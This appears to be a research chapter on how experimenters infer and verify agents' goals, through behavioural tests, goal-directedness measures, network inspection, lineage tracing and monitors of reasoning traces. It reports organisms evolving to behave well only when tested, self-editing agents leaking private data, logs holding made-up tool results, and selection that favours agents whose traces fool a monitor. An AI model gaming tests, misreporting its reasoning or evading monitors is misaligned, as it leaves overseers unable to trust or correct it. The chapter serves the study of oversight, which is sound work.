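A behavioral test can stop working if its results decide which agents survive. Lehman and colleagues describe how this happened to Charles Ofria, who studied digital organisms, small programs that copy themselves. To stop mutations from speeding up their reproduction, his system measured each mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. Rates stayed constant at first but later rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to stop reproducing when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and reproduced quickly everywhere else.

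Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but reproduction rates kept rising. The organisms now randomly performed or skipped the tasks that speed up reproduction, so a fast organism had a fair chance of being slow during its test.

A rough calculation shows why more tests would not have solved the problem. Suppose an organism performs such a task a fraction q of the time and benefits in proportion to q. It has to get through k tests, each of which removes it if it performs the task during that test. Its expected benefit is proportional to

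q(1 − q)ᵏ,

which is greatest at q = 1/(k + 1). With one test, the organism does best by performing the task half the time. With nine tests, it does best by performing the task a tenth of the time, and 39 percent of such organisms pass all nine. The expected benefit falls from 25 to 4 percent of what an untested organism would get, but selection still favors it.

Ofria finally succeeded by tracking reproduction rates along each lineage and removing, in real time, any organism that would have reproduced faster than its ancestors. With this method, there was no separate test environment for the organisms to respond to.

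Evolution can adapt organisms to a test even if they have no concept of one. A designer can prevent this by testing only finished agents and never using the results to choose parents. But discarding an agent that fails and running the search again is also a form of selection. If every run produces an agent with the wrong goal, and 3 percent of such agents pass by luck, the chance that at least one passes within 23 runs is just over 50 percent.

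### Inferring a reward from behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from an agent's behavior to a reward that would explain it. In the version that MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, describe, the experimenter chooses some features f₁, f₂ and so on, such as brightness, battery level and collisions. A program then builds a model agent that imitates the real one on these features but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. For a single decision, the model chooses action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

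exp(E[w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … | a, s]).

The program adjusts the weights w₁, w₂ and so on until the model matches the agent, and the experimenter interprets the final weights as the agent's reward.

Many rewards fit the same behavior. Doubling every reward leaves the best behavior unchanged, and so does adding shaping rewards. If every outcome earns the same reward, every behavior is optimal.

An agent's limits also make its objective harder to infer from its behavior, especially when its reward was evolved. In Singh and colleagues' hidden-worm experiment, the best reward was mostly for variety. Someone who watched that agent search the corridors and eat worms, and assumed it remembered where it had looked, would probably conclude that it valued little besides worms.

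MacDermott and colleagues ask a different question: how strongly does the behavior suggest that the agent pursues a given goal at all? Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of the agent's actions. For a goal expressed as a utility function U,

MEG(U) = max over β of E[Σ (log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n))].

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the agent's decisions, and the expectation E is over the agent's actual behavior. π_β is a model agent that pursues U with skill β. In a one-step task, it chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). It acts at random if β is 0 and almost perfectly if β is large. MEG therefore measures how much better the best such model predicts the agent's actions than random guessing does.

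In one example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and moves toward it 80 percent of the time. The best model also moves toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, and the average logarithm of the probability it assigns to the mouse's actual move is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves toward the cheese gets the maximum of 0.69, and so does one that always moves away from it, because β can be negative.

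To apply the same calculation to the charger robot, suppose it turns left or right and always goes to the lamp. If the lamp and the charger are on the same side in every trial, both goals score 0.69. If they are on opposite sides in a tenth of the trials, the lamp still scores 0.69 but the charger scores 0.37. If they are on opposite sides in half the trials, the charger scores 0. MEG quantifies the evidence for each goal, but the experimenter still has to create conditions in which the two goals would lead to different behaviour.

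MEG can also suggest a narrower goal than the one the agent has. MacDermott and colleagues tested it on optimal agents in a small grid world with a cliff, and extended the goal area from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell as the area grew, because more behaviors did well on the easier task and success became weaker evidence of a goal. MEG stayed high when a program searched for the utility function that best fit the behavior. The agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their paths better than the true reward did.

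An agent's MEG score depends on what the experimenter chooses to measure. Any agent that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the uninformative goal of performing exactly those actions. If the experimenter leaves out what the agent pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. The method also requires running other policies in the agent's environment and may take too much computation for large problems. MacDermott and colleagues have tried it only on small ones.

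### Looking inside a small network

Inspecting a network's connections is sometimes enough to rule out a goal. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment by Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune in which networks had to learn during their lives which objects were food and which were poison. The high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input, so they could hardly be learning about the objects. Food and poison had always alternated, and the networks alternated between eating and not eating. The researchers solved the problem by randomizing the order.

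In a lesion study, researchers disable one unit at a time or hold its output at a fixed value. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues did this to their foragers and found what they call a command neuron, a single hidden unit that switches the agent between exploring and grazing. Holding this unit on made the agent explore even in the middle of the food zone, and holding it off made the agent graze even where there was no food.

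Recordings of the command neuron showed that, in agents with a position sensor, it was off in and near the southwest corner and on elsewhere, regardless of where the food was. In agents without the sensor, eating switched it off, and it came back on after about five steps on average. These agents stayed in any area with enough food because they grazed for a short while after each meal, not because they represented the food zone as a place.

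In this mechanism, the delay before the neuron came back on depended partly on random signals from the poison. When the researchers removed all the poison, a test few experimenters would think to run, the agents' performance fell by 10 percent, even though the task should have been easier.

Disabling units one at a time can miss functions that several units share. In one of these agents, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues held each hidden unit in turn at its average activity, and this made a significant difference only for the command neuron. Yet the other hidden units together produced the signals that timed the agent's memory. Agents that evolved with the food zone in the middle of the arena also switched between modes of behavior, but no single unit controlled the switch.

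*What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution*, a textbook chapter, describes a remedy in which experimenters disturb many combinations of units and estimate each unit's Shapley value. This measure from game theory is a unit's average contribution over all the orders in which the units could be added. Suppose units A and B each suffice to make a robot brake. Disabling either one alone changes nothing, so a simple lesion study would make both seem unimportant. But whichever unit is added first contributes all of the braking, and each comes first in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of one half. With 30 units there are over a billion combinations, so experimenters have to work with a sample.

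A complete list of contributions doesn't explain how the units produce the behavior. Beer tried to explain it for the circle-catching agent by treating the network, the body and the falling object as one system. Sixteen equations describe how this system changes, one for each of the network's 14 units and two for the object's horizontal and vertical positions. Beer plotted the object's position against the activity of one hidden unit for 24 starting positions. The paths formed two bundles, one for objects that started on the left and one for objects that started on the right. The bundles crossed each time the agent scanned past the object.

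With a circle, the bundles crossed three times and then merged at the center, so the agent ended up under the circle. As Beer made the object more like a diamond, the bundles gradually unwound. At a width of about 40 units, they happened to merge at their third crossing, and the agent caught the object. The odd catches therefore come from the timing of the agent's scanning movements, not from a second goal.

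Beer needed a long analysis to explain a network of 14 units, and it describes the agent's movements without identifying a goal. He argues that behavior arises from the interaction of network, body and environment and can't be attributed to any one of them alone. If so, an experimenter may find no goal stored in a network, even if the agent behaves very consistently. The textbook chapter reports a similar limit for evolved walking circuits of three to five units. Researchers could identify what some of the circuits' building blocks did, but not others.

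### Finding and changing a goal in a larger network

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights. During training, the cheese was always in a 5-by-5 area in the upper right corner. The network learned by reinforcement rather than evolution, but their methods work on any network that an experimenter can run and edit.

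The researchers first studied the network's behavior in 5,000 new mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner split. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4 percent of the time, while predicting from three distances, including the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, was right 82.4 percent of the time. The straight-line distance mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps, so seeing cheese nearby seems to draw the network toward it. They conclude that the network has at least two goals and that the maze affects which one it pursues.

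To find the cheese goal inside the network, researchers looked at 128 channels about halfway through it, each a 16-by-16 grid of activity. In 11 of them, the active spot moved with the cheese. The researchers then ran the network on one maze but replaced the activity in these 11 channels with activity recorded in another maze. The network's preferred move at the split changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence behavior mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

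Changing one number out of 32,768 was often enough to send the network to another part of the maze. To measure this effect, the researchers calculated how likely the network was to take each step on the direct path to a chosen square, averaged over all the squares in small mazes. The average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. It was higher still when they moved the cheese itself, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the researchers had not found.

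This is stronger evidence than a correlation between activity and cheese, because changing the activity changed the behavior. But the researchers knew in advance to look for cheese, and could move it to see which channels responded. They did not locate the part of the network responsible for going to the corner. With an unfamiliar agent, an experimenter would first need some idea of what it might be pursuing.

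### Reading rewards, code and ancestry

When evolution sets an explicit reward, a designer can read it. In Kanagawa and Doya's simulation, the evolved weights showed that some agents got nearly all their reward from moving, which nobody could have learned just by watching them eat. But the reward doesn't determine what an agent has learned. Ackley and Littman's population behaved well from birth although its inherited evaluations had decayed, so a designer who read only the evaluations would have expected much worse behavior.

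Evolved harnesses can also be read, since they consist of code and text. Das and colleagues print some of the edits behind the safety failures in SEABench. One agent wrote itself a skill for recovering lost information about a task, with instructions to reconstruct the task from available evidence rather than ask the user. Later, a user asked for a security review based strictly on cited records, with any gaps clearly marked. The agent marked several gaps but still inferred a shared office network and a timeline. Someone who had read the skill could have predicted this kind of failure.

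If the search has stored every version, an experimenter can find out when a behavior entered the lineage. Suppose the last of 64 successive versions shares private data and the first does not. The experimenter tests version 32, then version 16 or 48 depending on the result, and needs at most six tests to find the first version that shares the data. This works if the behavior appeared once and never went away. If the behavior occurs only some of the time, each test needs many runs. In networks evolved with NEAT, the innovation numbers also record the order in which connections arose.

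The experimenter can then undo that one edit in the final version and test it again. Shao and colleagues did something similar when they ran agents with and without their stored memories, and the unsafe choices disappeared when the memories were removed.

Without such a test, blaming a particular edit is risky. Another SEABench agent gave itself an instruction to always include insurance numbers in administrative output, and later put them in a dinner message to the user's friend. That instruction may not have caused the leak, because the user's request for the message had also asked for the numbers. The agent's twin, which could not edit itself, handled the same request safely, so self-editing probably mattered. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison attributes failures to self-editing as a whole, and that blaming one edit would require a twin that lacks only that edit.

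Reading also fails when an edit looks harmless, like the step in Shao and colleagues' workflow experiment that ended up selecting working malware.

### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this reasoning trace may reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. Das and colleagues compared the traces of Kimi K2.5 agents that had edited themselves with those of their twins. A language model marked every risk in each trace, such as an unsupported claim or a sensitive detail, and noted whether the agent later corrected it. The self-editing agents left 46.6 percent of these risks uncorrected, compared with 27.8 percent for their twins.

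The researchers used this difference to build a monitor. A classifier looks for suspicious patterns in the marked-up trace, such as a risk that enters the plan and stays there. If it finds one, a language model checks whether the risk is still part of the latest plan. The monitor flags the output only if the classifier and the language model both give high enough scores. On 192 held-out traces, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones.

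These rates would be less useful where harm is rare. If 1 percent of 10,000 outputs were harmful, the monitor would raise about 71 correct alarms and 964 false ones. People could still use it to select outputs to check, but using it to block outputs automatically would stop a great deal of ordinary work.

The monitor caught 90.0 percent of harmful outputs when agents had edited their instructions and 88.9 percent when they had edited their memory procedures, but only 54.8 percent when they had edited tools or skills. If a tool reveals private details by default, an agent can cause harm by calling it even when the agent's reasoning is innocent. Das and colleagues therefore recommend checking the outputs as well.

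A designer may also be unable to see the full trace. Grok 4.3's traces are encrypted, and the summaries available to users mostly restate the task. GPT 5.6 Luna's summaries are more informative, but the share of uncorrected risks in them fell slightly when agents could edit themselves, from 29.6 to 27.6 percent. The same agents had failed 30 percent of the safety tests. Das and colleagues attribute this mismatch to details lost in the summaries. A monitor that relied on the summaries could miss the change in behavior.

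Even a full trace is text that the model produces, and it can be false. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's logs contained made-up tool results, and a model could describe its reasons just as inaccurately. SEABench's results show that traces help predict harmful outputs, which is useful even if they don't accurately describe how the model reached its decision.

Using the monitor to choose parents would make it less reliable, for the same reason that Ofria's test failed. Suppose a population contains 100 harmful agents and 100 safe ones. At the measured rates, the monitor would remove about 71 harmful agents and 10 safe ones, reducing the harmful share from 50 to 24 percent. But the 29 remaining harmful agents are those whose traces the monitor did not flag. If their offspring also produce traces that look harmless, a second round will remove few of them, and the search will have selected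 for such traces.

### Checking a method on planted goals

A designer who doesn't know an agent's goal can't tell whether a method has missed it. One way to measure a method's reliability is to give agents a known goal, hide it from the people who apply the method, and see whether they find it. Evolution makes this easy because the designer can run one search that rewards robots for reaching a lamp and another that rewards them for reaching a charger in a different place. Auditors then use the method to sort 20 of the robots, presented in random order, by goal. If they guessed, they would get 15 or more right only about 2 percent of the time.

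The designer can also vary what the auditors have access to. If they can run the robots only in rooms where the lamp hangs over the charger, the robots' behavior won't help them, and auditors who succeed must have used the weights or the ancestry. Comparing the results would show how much each kind of access adds.

The auditors in this example know there are only two possibilities, so their success at finding planted goals may not carry over to goals that evolved unnoticed. By contrast, nobody had listed "catch objects about 40 units wide" as a possible behavior of Beer's agent before the tests revealed it.
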